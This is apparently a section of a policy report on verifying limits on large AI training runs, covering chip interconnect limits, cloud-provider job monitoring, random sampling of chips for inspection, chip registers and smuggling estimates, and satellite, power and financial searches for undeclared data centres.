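Limiting the connections between chips would physically prevent some kinds of work. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inference could continue almost normally because text answers are small, but a large training run could not, because its groups would have to exchange corrections to the model's weights after every step. Scher and Thiergart think operators could set this up with minor changes to existing technology, and the auditor would not have to see any code.

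By a rough calculation, the limit could make a large training run last for centuries. Suppose a group produces 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. The fingerprinting proposal assumes that each token travels in about 200 bytes of packaging, so the group needs a connection of 20 megabytes a second. One exchange of corrections for a model with a trillion 16-bit weights would be 2 terabytes and take 28 hours over that connection. With one exchange per step, a run of 100,000 steps would last over 300 years.

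Researchers are learning to train with much less communication, which weakens this limit. Seferis and Fist cite experiments on small models that needed 500 times less communication. If that worked at full scale, a 300-year run would take less than eight months. But the operator could add the packaging outside the group and send only about 4 bytes per token through the slow link. The limit could then be 50 times lower, and the run would take about 30 years even with the 500-fold saving.

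A single isolated group would need two and a half years at full speed to reach 10^25 FLOP, but only 90 days to reach 10^24. Link limits could therefore remove the need to audit the 35,000 inference chips for thresholds of 10^25 and above, but they would not be enough to enforce MIRI's ban.

### What cloud providers can see

Many developers rent their chips, and the companies they rent from already have much of the information that an auditor wants. Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024, in *Governing Through the Cloud*, that cloud providers should act as intermediaries for regulators, keeping records, checking customers and sometimes enforcing the rules. Seferis and Fist build on that work and list what providers can record:

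- **Identity.** Providers know a customer's name, billing address and payment details, and the internet addresses and times of access. Laws on customer identification already require some of this.
- **Orders.** Customers must specify how many chips of which type they want, and for how long.
- **Site measurements.** Providers track energy use, the speed of connections between machines, and the amount of data that enters and leaves.
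- **Chip measurements.** Some providers also record how busy each chip and its memory are.

Providers don't collect the customer's code, training data or settings, because that would violate the customer's privacy. They can see, for example, that 5,000 connected chips were busy for two months, but not what the computation produced.

Seferis and Fist propose a simple rule for sorting jobs. The provider compares each job's total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines with three limits. A job above all three counts as training, a job above one or two as potentially training, and a job below all three as something other than training. They argue that an operator can add misleading activity to a job but cannot remove the computing that training needs, so a disguised run still exceeds the limits.

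The sorting matters because a customer can split a run among several accounts or providers, with each part under the legal threshold. Some bank customers similarly break up large cash deposits to avoid a report. The proposed remedy is a program that would total, for each customer, the operations of jobs that follow one another and of simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data. If the total operations or the average speed exceeds a limit, an inspector would take a closer look.

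For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist would examine individual jobs that use about 10^24 FLOP or more. They would set the limit on computing speed so low that a run just below it would need at least three or four years to reach the threshold, by which time the model would be obsolete. Over three years, that limit equals an average of about 1,060 H100s. A threshold of 10^25 would lower it to 106 H100s, and one of 10^24 to 11. Inspectors would deal with a modest number of large customers at the 10^26 threshold, but would have to look into many ordinary businesses and university laboratories at 10^24.

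The program can only add up jobs that are reported to it, so providers would have to share reports with each other or with a central body. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that providers do this only in part and that the main obstacle is political. They also assume that fewer than ten providers can host the training of a leading model. That may be true of a whole run, but a run could be split among providers with a thousand or so chips each, and there are probably many more of those.

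The method would also fail if the parts of a run could train almost independently, exchanging hardly any data. Seferis and Fist consider this unproven for large models, since the experiments so far used four servers of eight H100s each. They argue that the traffic would be noticeable even if it were cut a thousandfold. For the trillion-weight model and 100,000 steps, each site would still send 200 terabytes, or 2 terabytes a day over 100 days. A video company might well send that much, so the volume alone would not reveal the run, although the regular timing might.

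Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is "probably both feasible and practical". They reasoned through the possible cases but did not run the program on real customer records. They accept a high rate of false alarms because few companies can afford to train leading models, but nobody has measured that rate. Any large customer that runs only inference would exceed the speed limit and be flagged as possibly training a model.

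### Objections to the monitoring

The cloud records show how much computing a customer used, but not what the customer wrote or calculated. Shavit had already rejected monitoring personal computers as too intrusive, and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP also excludes small cloud customers. A low threshold would include more of them, which considerably weakens this answer to privacy concerns.

Recording network traffic raises a harder privacy problem, because at many sites the traffic consists of people's conversations with a chatbot. The auditor receives only hashes and is unlikely to check any particular conversation. If a site answers a billion requests a day and the auditor checks 3,200 of them, each has about a one in 300,000 chance of being checked. But the operator has to keep the text of every conversation for as long as the agreement requires, in case the auditor asks for it. A user who deletes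 a conversation would reasonably expect it to be gone, and a store of everything people have typed would attract hackers and police requests. Keeping the records for weeks instead of years would reduce the danger, but the auditor could then no longer re-examine old evidence with better methods.

**Trade secrets.** Physical measurements can reveal more than the auditor needs. Kimpson and colleagues cite experiments in which observers worked out a model's design from a chip's magnetic field or its memory traffic. A sensor on every chip that takes 200,000 readings a second is a greater risk to a developer than a meter for the whole site that takes two. Developers have good reason to insist on the site meter where it is sufficient. Where it isn't, on-site equipment could analyse the chip readings and pass on only the alarms, and the operator could check the outgoing messages as it would in the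 fingerprinting design.

The instruments are probably the cheapest part of the accounting. Cloud providers already collect most of the data that Seferis and Fist want, and a site-level meter is a modest device. Storing network traffic costs more. If the 35,000 inference chips in the example produced tokens at the rate assumed above, the operator would have to store nearly half a petabyte a day, including the packaging around the tokens. That would fill about 2,000 large hard disks every quarter, but the storage would still cost little compared with 100,000 AI chips.

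Lost flexibility may cost operators more. A company that uses its chips for inference by day and experiments by night could not do this if they were behind slow links, so it would have to buy more chips or accept closer inspection of the ones it has. The auditor's largest expense would be following up alarms, and nobody can estimate that expense until someone has measured false alarm rates at a working data centre.

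Governments could misuse a central record of who rents how much computing to follow a foreign competitor's plans, favour a domestic company or put pressure on an organisation they dislike. The worry is realistic because the American rule on rented computing already restricts trade based on who ultimately owns the customer.

Seferis and Fist suggest that providers report customers under code numbers instead of legal names. This protects small customers better than large ones, because a customer with 20,000 chips is easy to recognise by size. Somebody must also hold a key linking each customer's code numbers at different providers, so that the customer's jobs can be added up. A legislature could give the key to a body outside the trade and police ministries, allow its use only after a total has been flagged, and require the body to publish how often the key is used. Those rules would restrain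 a government that respects its own courts, but customers under other governments would have little protection once the record existed.

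## Working out how many chips to inspect

An auditor who doubts an operator's records can inspect the chips. A large data centre has too many chips to inspect individually, so inspectors draw a random sample. The sample has to be large enough that it would very probably include at least one chip from a forbidden run.

### Simple random sampling

Suppose a store holds N items, of which d are bad, and an inspector checks n of them at random. Each bad item has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping the sample, so all d escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. To find at least one bad item with probability p, the inspector sets that expression equal to 1 − p and solves for n:

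n ≈ N × (1 − (1 − p)^(1/d))

For a store of 10,000 items and a detection probability of 90%, the formula gives:

| Bad items among 10,000 | Items to inspect |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 |
| 100 | 228 |
| 10 | 2,057 |
| 1 | 9,000 |

As with re-run training segments, the required sample depends on the share of items that are bad, so finding one of 100 bad items in a store of a million takes almost 23,000 inspections. Each time the number of bad items falls tenfold, the sample grows almost tenfold, until the inspector is checking nearly everything.

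The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) samples nuclear material this way because its inspectors seldom have time to check everything a plant has declared. It sets d to the number of items an operator would have to falsify to obtain a "significant quantity" of material, roughly enough for one bomb. The agency's formula is an approximation, but *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing* found that an exact calculation reduces the sample by at most three items. For AI chips, the run threshold replaces the significant quantity, and d is the number of chips a run of that size would occupy.

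A clean sample does not prove that nothing is wrong. The North American Plant Protection Organization says that when inspectors check plants for pests, sampling can show only that an infestation is below a certain level, with a certain confidence. If 50 of 10,000 items were bad, an inspector who checked 228 would find nothing 32% of the time.

### Shavit's formula

A chip used in a forbidden run looks like any other chip, so an inspector needs evidence of what the chip did. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware provides this evidence by saving the hash of a weight snapshot. The inspector also checks the chip's serial number to confirm that the operator has not sold it, and looks for signs of tampering.

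Shavit's formula for the number of chips to sample is:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × (Tm / T)

- **s** is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period.
- **p** is the detection probability.
- **H** is the run threshold in FLOP.
- **a** is the number of FLOP one chip can perform in a day.
- **T** is the length of the forbidden run in days.
- **C** is the number of chips the operator owns.
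- **f** is the average number of snapshots each chip saves per day.
- **Tm** is the length of the monitoring period in days. It is also the longest the auditor is prepared to wait after a run ends before detecting it.

The fraction H / (a × T × C) is the share of the operator's chips that the run occupies. The expression 1 − e^(−f × Tm) is the probability that a chip in the run saves at least one snapshot during the monitoring period.

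Suppose an operator with 100,000 H100s does a training run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which Shavit projected for a language model with 280 billion weights. The run takes about 114,600 chip-days at full speed. That is 3,819 chips for 30 days, or 3.8% of the operator's stock. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will have saved at least one within 30 days, so a randomly chosen chip has a 3.6% chance of holding a snapshot from the run. Inspectors need to check 62 or 63 chips a month, or about 760 a year, to have a 90% chance of finding at least one such chip each month.

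Shavit's own table gives 771. The formula produces that figure if the run lasts a year and occupies only 314 chips. These are some of his other results, all for 90% detection within 30 days:

| Run | Size (FLOP) | Inspections a year, 1,000 chips owned | 100,000 chips owned | 10 million chips owned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM (2022) | 2.6 × 10^24 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
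| Projected, 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10^24 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected, 1 trillion weights | 1.3 × 10^26 | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| Projected, 10 trillion weights | 1.3 × 10^28 | – | – | 58 |

The dashes mark runs that the operator could not finish within a year. For a given run, the number of inspections is a nearly constant share of the chips owned. For the run in the third row, that share is about 0.77% a year, whether the operator has a thousand chips or ten million.

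An operator gains very little by changing how many chips a run uses and for how long. Using fewer chips for longer makes the run harder to detect in a single round of inspections, but gives the auditor more rounds. Shavit calculates that stretching a run to 100 times its original length lowers the detection probability by less than 5%. Using more chips for less time makes detection more likely. If the run in the example used 38,190 chips for a tenth of their time, only 26% of them would save a snapshot from it in 30 days, but the run would involve ten times as many chips. The same 62 inspections would then catch it with a probability above 99%.

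Nuclear inspectors value the same property. *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification* (Sanborn, 1981) shows that the IAEA's approach makes detection depend on the total amount falsified, not on how the operator spreads it over the items.

### Inspecting the world's chips

Shavit also asked how many inspectors it would take to monitor every AI chip in the world. He assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and wanted a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. He estimated that this would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that requires about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

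His formula gives the following results for 20.2 million H100-equivalents, the estimate of the world's stock that Koopmanschap and Barten take from Epoch AI:

| Run threshold | Inspections a year | Inspectors, at 1,000 chips each | Share of all chips inspected each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 15,000 | 15 | 0.08% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 154,000 | 154 | 0.8% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.5 million | 1,540 | 8% |

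These figures don't change if newer chips can each count as several H100s. When the same computing power sits in fewer, faster chips, a run also occupies fewer of them, so its share of the stock stays the same. But if an operator has both fast and slow chips, the auditor should sample them in proportion to their speed. Otherwise a run on the fastest chips would be less likely to appear in the sample than an equally large run on slower ones.

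The stock is growing, and its size is uncertain. The figure comes from sales, and in most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the high end is about twice the low end. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, and it estimates that perhaps only 16 million of these H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. Idle chips still belong in the sample because an operator could install them later.

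Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, another Epoch AI analysis, puts the growth in total computing power at 2.6-fold. ixbt.com's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives the period as the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. From about 12 million H100-equivalents in mid-2025, the stock would have grown to about 31 million a year later, almost exactly what Shavit assumed in 2023. The number of inspectors in the table would then rise to about 24, 240 and 2,400.

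As the stock of chips grows, a fixed number of inspectors would quickly become less likely to catch a run of a given size. If 154 inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a run of 10^25 FLOP and the stock then grew 2.6-fold in a year, their chance would fall to 59%, and after another such year to 29%. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the world is on course for about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028. If the stock grew tenfold, keeping the same chance of catching a run of the same size would take ten times as many inspections.

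Two other inputs could change the staff estimate several-fold, in opposite directions. Shavit assumes that a forbidden run uses every chip at full speed. If the chips ran at the 15% to 35% of full speed that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training, the run would occupy three to seven times as many chips, and 23 to 54 inspectors would be enough for the 10^25 threshold. But Shavit is also guessing that an inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, or four or five per working day. If an inspector could check only one a day, the same threshold would need about 700 inspectors. Companies could help to establish the real rate by letting officials practise on real data centres, as Shavit suggests.

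Travel also takes time, so Shavit expects the rate to be easier to reach if operators send the selected chips to a central site. At the 10^25 threshold, a data centre with 2,000 H100s would have about 15 chip inspections a year, so an inspector might travel there for a single chip. The auditor could instead visit a random tenth of all sites each month and inspect ten times as many chips at each. That would cut trips by 90%, but a run at a single site would have only a 10% chance of a visit in any month. Later visits could still find the run because the hashes stay on the chips, and the chance of at least one visit within a year would be 72%.

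Operators should not know when inspectors will come. Baker's earlier paper, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), recommends visits at random times and on short notice. The inspectors would choose chips by their unique identifiers, and the operator would have to produce exactly those chips.

### What a lower threshold costs

For a 90% chance of detection within 30 days, the formula gives a yearly number of inspections about 2.4 times the number of threshold-sized runs that all the chips together could complete in a year. The world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents could complete about 64,000 runs of 10^25 FLOP a year at full speed, hence the 154,000 inspections in the table. They could complete ten times as many runs of 10^24 FLOP, so lowering the threshold tenfold requires ten times as many inspections.

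Lowering the threshold adds far fewer inspectors for audits of declared runs than for chip inspections, because the number of audits depends on how many large models developers actually train. By the earlier estimate, about 16 inspectors could closely audit the declared models above 10^25 FLOP, and a threshold of 10^24 would perhaps double or triple that number. Chip inspections would need almost ten times as many people as those audits at 10^25, and more than five times the IAEA's 2021 inspector force at 10^24.

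An auditor who wants a low threshold can save inspectors by accepting a lower detection probability:

| Run threshold | Inspectors for 50% detection | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 5 | 15 | 31 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 46 | 154 | 309 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 465 | 1,540 | 3,090 |

With 465 inspectors, a company that trained a forbidden model with 10^24 FLOP would still have a 50% chance of being caught. That might deter a business with a reputation to lose, but perhaps not a government that thinks the model is vital to its security.

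Faster detection also requires more inspections. If the auditor wanted to catch a run within 7 days of its end instead of 30, only half the run's chips would be sure to have saved a recent snapshot, and the number of inspections would almost double. More frequent snapshots would solve this but would also slow the operator's legitimate training.

The IAEA reduces its workload by using more than one kind of measurement. Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, describe a series of increasingly sensitive measurements on ever smaller samples. Inspectors also use seals and cameras so they can check material less often, according to NEI Magazine, a nuclear trade journal. An auditor of AI chips could seal switched-off racks and check the seal instead of every selected chip. Reading serial numbers is probably quick enough to do for many chips,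 so the auditor could do the slow examination for tampering on a smaller group.

### When the assumptions fail

Shavit's figures depend on four conditions that do not hold today or that an operator could undermine. Each failure has the same effect on the calculation, because it reduces the share of the forbidden computing that inspectors can find. A sample designed for 90% detection then performs as follows:

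| Share of the evidence within the inspectors' reach | Actual detection probability |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 68% |
| 25% | 44% |
| 10% | 21% |
| None | 0% |

The first condition is that chips run the logging firmware. No operator has deployed it, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns of a significant lead time before changes to hardware or software reach commercial production. Without the firmware, an inspector can confirm that the operator still has a chip but learns nothing about what the chip computed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests repurposing chips' existing counters as an interim measure for domestic regulators whose cloud providers cooperate. A counter could show how much work a chip did, but not which model it trained.

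Chips sold before the firmware became compulsory would leave a gap in coverage for some time. If the world's computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year, they would still provide 38% of it after one year and 15% after two. Shavit's scheme would also have to exempt chips that do other work, such as climate modelling, until someone finds a reliable way to tell that work from training.

Failed logging would show up as missing snapshots. If each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, about 5% of chips that trained continuously for 30 days should have none from that period. In a sample of 62 such chips, the inspector would expect about three without a snapshot. Twelve would almost certainly mean that the firmware was faulty or that the operator had interfered with it.

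The second condition is a complete register of chips. Sampling from the register cannot reveal a run that takes place entirely on unregistered chips. Public data are far from complete. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts a significant minority of computing power under "Other" and does not count chips smuggled into China.

Shavit would start the register at the factories, because fewer than two dozen could make chips of this quality in 2023. If chips went missing on the way to a buyer, their last recorded holder would be responsible. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes random audits of such a register and argues that they need not cover every chip, because training a leading model would require diverting a great many.

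Inspectors can pick chips from the register and ask the operator to produce them, to find out whether any are missing. For an operator with 100,000 chips, the 771 yearly inspections would have a 90% chance of detecting the loss of 300. Inspectors can also pick chips from the racks and look them up in the register, to check that it is complete. Neither test covers sites that the inspectors do not know about, although a gap between the factories' output and the register's total would be a warning.

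The third condition is that the forbidden run reaches at least twice the threshold. Inspectors can use only snapshots from after the run crosses the threshold, because earlier ones would look the same if the operator had stopped below it. The detection probability falls to about 68% if the run reaches only 1.5 times the threshold, and to about 21% if it reaches only 1.1 times.

Shavit suggests halving the threshold used in the formula if this gap matters, which doubles the number of inspections. To catch a run before it reaches the limit, the auditor would have to lower that threshold further. He also thinks that missing a violation of less than twofold may have limited consequences, since a model's errors shrink slowly as its compute grows. That argument is reasonable for a threshold well below the danger level, but not for a ban whose drafters consider its threshold only just low enough.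 Warning signs would be many declared runs that end just short of the threshold, or a declared run that starts from the weights of another run.

The fourth condition is that owners do not collude. Suppose ten companies with 100,000 chips each share a forbidden run equally. If the auditor inspects only one of them, it can find only a tenth of the evidence, and the chance of detection is 21%. If it inspects all ten at the same yearly rate, the chance returns to 90%. Shavit recommends that an international auditor treat all the world's chips as a single stock, as the worldwide figures above already do. Those figures would be wrong only if some owners escaped inspection, for example because their government had not joined the agreement.

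An inspector would probably detect collusion between companies that split a training run by asking for the transcript behind a snapshot. A company with a tenth of the run would either have no complete transcript or present one that used far more computing than its chips could supply. Collusion between an operator and the chip maker is harder to detect, because firmware with a hidden way to switch off logging could pass every inspection. As a partial remedy, Shavit proposes that chip makers publish the designs of their security components so that suspicious governments can examine them. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD have agreed to use one such open design, Caliptra.

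## Finding chips that nobody has declared

Sampling works only for chips on the register. An auditor can roughly estimate how many others exist by subtracting the chips it can account for from the total that chip makers have sold.

### How much of the world's stock has a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten do this subtraction with data from Epoch AI. They report that Epoch AI could name the owner of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and had located the sites that house 15% of them. These figures are in H100-equivalents, not physical chips, as Epoch AI's analysis *Largest AI Data Center* makes clear. A Google TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100s and an old Nvidia A100 as about a third of one, so an inspector who counted physical chips would get a different total.

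The 15% figure is out of date. It probably comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which announced a database of 13 American sites in November 2025. Those sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had delivered by then. Coverage rose to 26% by the end of March 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts it at 44% by September. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the database gives 46% for 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

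Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute, counting chips sold by about the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Declarations from these five companies would therefore cover most of it. Another 22%, or 4.5 million H100-equivalents, had no named owner. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of these to Chinese customers as a group, and the rest belong to other buyers, including small firms and some that nobody has identified. Koopmanschap and Barten put the number with no known owner between hundreds of thousands and millions. The world's stock had grown to about 31 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, so about 7 million would lack a named owner if the share were still 22%.

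Epoch AI estimates who owns AI chips without tracking individual chips. Its *Methodology* starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five biggest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI then divides that half using analysts' estimates, which gives Microsoft about 21% of the revenue and Meta about 13% in 2025, and checks whether the companies' capital spending fits. For every 10 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia sells, an error of one percentage point in a company's share assigns 100,000 of them to the wrong owner. The method can show that Microsoft owns a great many chips, but it is too imprecise to show that 10,000 of them are missing.

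Most of the sites that Epoch AI has not located are probably not being hidden. Its researchers work from public sources and concentrate on large sites that opened in 2024 or later. Globaia's *The Build-out* counts only three Chinese sites among the 86 in the September database. Under an agreement, owners would have to declare the addresses of the other sites, and inspectors would search only for any sites they left out.

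### What smugglers have moved

Smuggling despite American export controls provides some evidence of how many chips are diverted when buyers want them badly enough. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of the AI compute in China.

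Epoch AI estimated the quantity twice, from opposite ends of the trade. On the export side, it added up alleged cases from indictments and press investigations and got almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of that total. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that denies wrongdoing. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites, leaving 50,000 chips, or about 111,000 H100-equivalents, unaccounted for.

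Epoch AI reduced these figures because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled them up to account for undiscovered cases. It assumed that investigators and journalists had found about 25% of the trade, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%, using detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud as a guide. The median estimate from the export side was about 530,000.

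On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. Following a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, it assumed 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added about a fifth for chips that buyers import without a dealer, which gave a median of about 700,000. Although Epoch AI gave the export side more weight, the blended figure of 660,000 is closer to the higher estimate because both distributions have long upper tails and averaging them raises the median.

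Two other estimates are similar. CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents up to the end of 2025. The agreement between the estimates is weak evidence that they are right, because ChinaTalk extended the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model. The total depends mostly on how much smuggling goes undetected. The same detected cases imply eight times as much smuggling at a detection rate of 10% as at a rate of 80%.

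The world total already includes smuggled chips because their makers recorded a sale, so an auditor who added them would count them twice. Smuggling makes the records wrong about who has the chips. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its figure for China, so several hundred thousand of the H100-equivalents it lists under buyers elsewhere are probably in China.

To run a hidden cluster, someone would also have to gather a useful number of smuggled chips in one place. Many dealers sold dozens or hundreds at a time, and one of the larger orders that reporters heard about was for 2,000. A small share of the smuggled chips could be enough, though. One per cent of the median estimate of smuggled chips is 6,600 H100s, which could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under six months at full speed.

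### Following new chips from the factory

Checking new AI chips is easier than finding old ones, because a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins the processor to its memory. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory these chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

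In the proposed system, inspectors would record each chip when the factory makes it, and again at testing, packaging and installation in a monitored data centre. The number of chips leaving each stage should equal the number arriving at the next, apart from those that failed and were scrapped. Owners would need permission to move a chip outside the monitored sites, and authorities would normally refuse it. Any factory that refused tracking would have to stop production.

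Inspectors could check the packaging plants' reports against deliveries from the three memory makers. If the makers had delivered enough memory for 100,000 more chips than the plants reported, inspectors would know something was wrong before visiting any data centre. After the chips are delivered, location checks like those in the pending Chip Security Act, or Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, could keep the record up to date.

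Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking stays effective when the run threshold falls, because it follows every chip individually. The record would still cover every chip, but as the threshold falls, fewer missing chips are enough for a run above it. The world's stock grew by about 19 million H100-equivalents in the year to mid-2026. If tracking had lost 0.1% of them, someone could have collected 19,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in two months at full speed, or in 6 to 13 months at the speeds Denain and Wu assume for pre-training. To keep losses below 1,000 H100-equivalents a year, tracking could lose no more than about 0.005% of new chips.

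It may be possible for chip makers, who know their own output, to account for all but 0.005% of their chips, but not for outsiders working from sales estimates. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports shipments of roughly 800,000 Google TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. An allowance of 0.005% would be 40 of those TPUs.

The system also needs the cooperation of every country with an advanced factory. Huawei designs and sells its AI chips in China, and foreign inspectors cannot enter Chinese plants unless China agrees to inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten analyse only technical feasibility and leave open how the United States and China would verify each other's tracking, which is probably the harder part.

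A secret chip factory is a smaller worry. Koopmanschap and Barten think one is infeasible today because plants for frontier chips are so large and complicated. If the threshold for training runs were much lower, older and simpler chips would be enough to exceed it, and a hidden plant for those is easier to imagine. Even then, they expect the plant would be easier to detect than the data centres it supplied.

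### Searching from above

Tracking cannot reveal a cluster of chips that left the factory before tracking began. Satellite images are the obvious way to look for such a cluster, and Epoch AI uses them extensively. Its researchers look for outdoor cooling equipment, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation together. They can also estimate a site's size by counting its cooling fans. At a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit document.

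But Epoch AI usually learns of a site from a company announcement, a news report or a third-party database. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county until they recognised the buildings. An operator hiding a site would not announce it. Researchers do sometimes come across a site by accident while studying another, but in general the 46% coverage is better evidence that images can confirm a reported site than that they can find one nobody has mentioned.

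A program by Joshua Clymer comes closer to a real search by classifying whether satellite images show a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test, about the size of a site with 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5 to 3.2 MW. A classifier that found half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time, so the test shows that small sites are harder to find but doesn't rule out finding them. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than open researchers can.

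Their explanation for the drop is convincing, however. Cooling towers and large chiller plants pay off only above about 5 to 10 MW, and they look out of place beside a building small enough to hold 10,000 H100s. Smaller sites can use ordinary equipment. The table gives their description of each size, with costs calculated from Epoch AI's rule of thumb of $38 billion per gigawatt:

| Size of site | Power | Cost | What shows from above | Data centres worldwide at or above this size |
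|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | $380 million | Cooling plant too large for the building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | $38 million | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | Between about 1,300 and 30,000 |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | $3.8 million | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The 10 MW limit is not firm for larger sites either, because some large commercial data centres have little visible cooling equipment. Epoch AI notes that its model cannot yet handle a standard Amazon design that can house tens of thousands of chips. The organisation expects such designs to become rarer as chips produce more heat in less space.

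Newer chips also do more computing per watt, so a site can hold more computing capacity without drawing more power. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data centre in the world, has 1.475 million H100-equivalents and draws 1,246 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*. At that ratio, a 10 MW site would hold almost 12,000 H100-equivalents. If chip efficiency doubled again, satellites that could only detect sites of 10 MW or more would miss clusters with up to twice as much computing capacity.

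A search program also has to avoid flagging ordinary buildings. Suppose a country has a million commercial buildings and the program wrongly flags one in a thousand. Inspectors would then have a thousand false leads for perhaps one real site. They could rule out many of these using the images or public records, but the rest would each need a local enquiry, which the country's government might oppose.

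Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, and from better angles, but they show only the outside of a building. A government can also close its airspace, so they are least available in the places an international auditor most needs to inspect. Sensors for sound, vibration or electromagnetic emissions must be placed near the suspected site. Koopmanschap and Barten class them as tools for confirming a suspicion, although they may be the best option for an underground facility, which cameras cannot see.

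### Following the electricity and the money

A training cluster draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike an office or a shop, so an electricity company's records can help identify a site that looks ordinary from above. A 10 MW customer with this pattern stands out, but it may not be an AI developer, because smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency miners have similar loads. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW.

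The table's estimates of the number of data centres come from Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who in 2023 gave a range of 335 to 1,325 with only 70% confidence. They warn that this range is probably an undercount, since it misses Chinese sites and some that companies run for themselves. Construction since then must have added many more.

If two inspectors spent a week at each data centre and worked 45 weeks a year, visiting every site above 10 MW once would take between 15 and 59 inspector-years. Visiting every site above 0.1 MW would take between 440 and 1,330, more than the 154 inspectors needed for chip sampling at a threshold of 10^25 FLOP under Shavit's formula. Even a sweep down to 0.1 MW would miss a site that its owner did not call a data centre. A 0.1 MW site's electrical load looks like that of millions of businesses with refrigerators or telephone equipment.

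Getting power records requires the electricity company's cooperation, which a state can refuse. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that an operator actively hiding a cluster of any size can defeat the method fairly easily. In a hostile country, normal-looking records are therefore weak evidence that no cluster exists, but an odd entry is still a good reason to look more closely.

Financial records also work best for large sites. A site with 10,000 H100s costs about $380 million, which a small company would find hard to spend without anyone noticing. The same spending would go unnoticed in the accounts of a company like Google, where it would be 0.4% of the roughly $90 billion in capital spending for 2025. Epoch AI finds Google's and Amazon's spending hard to interpret because it mixes purchased chips with chips of their own design and, in Amazon's case, with warehouses. A government's budget for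 such a site may be secret.

Trade records are more promising because they cover the chips themselves. Epoch AI's open database uses customs and production data to estimate which countries AI chips end up in. An auditor with access to the original customs declarations could compare each importer's purchases with the chips at its declared sites. This would reveal a gap like Megaspeed's without satellite images. The comparison fails when a declaration falsely describes the chips as something else, so an auditor would also want the seller's records.

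Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, six include satellites and only two include financial intelligence. For small sites, financial intelligence seems more useful than satellites. A rack of chips in a rented building isn't visible from space, but its purchase may leave a financial record.

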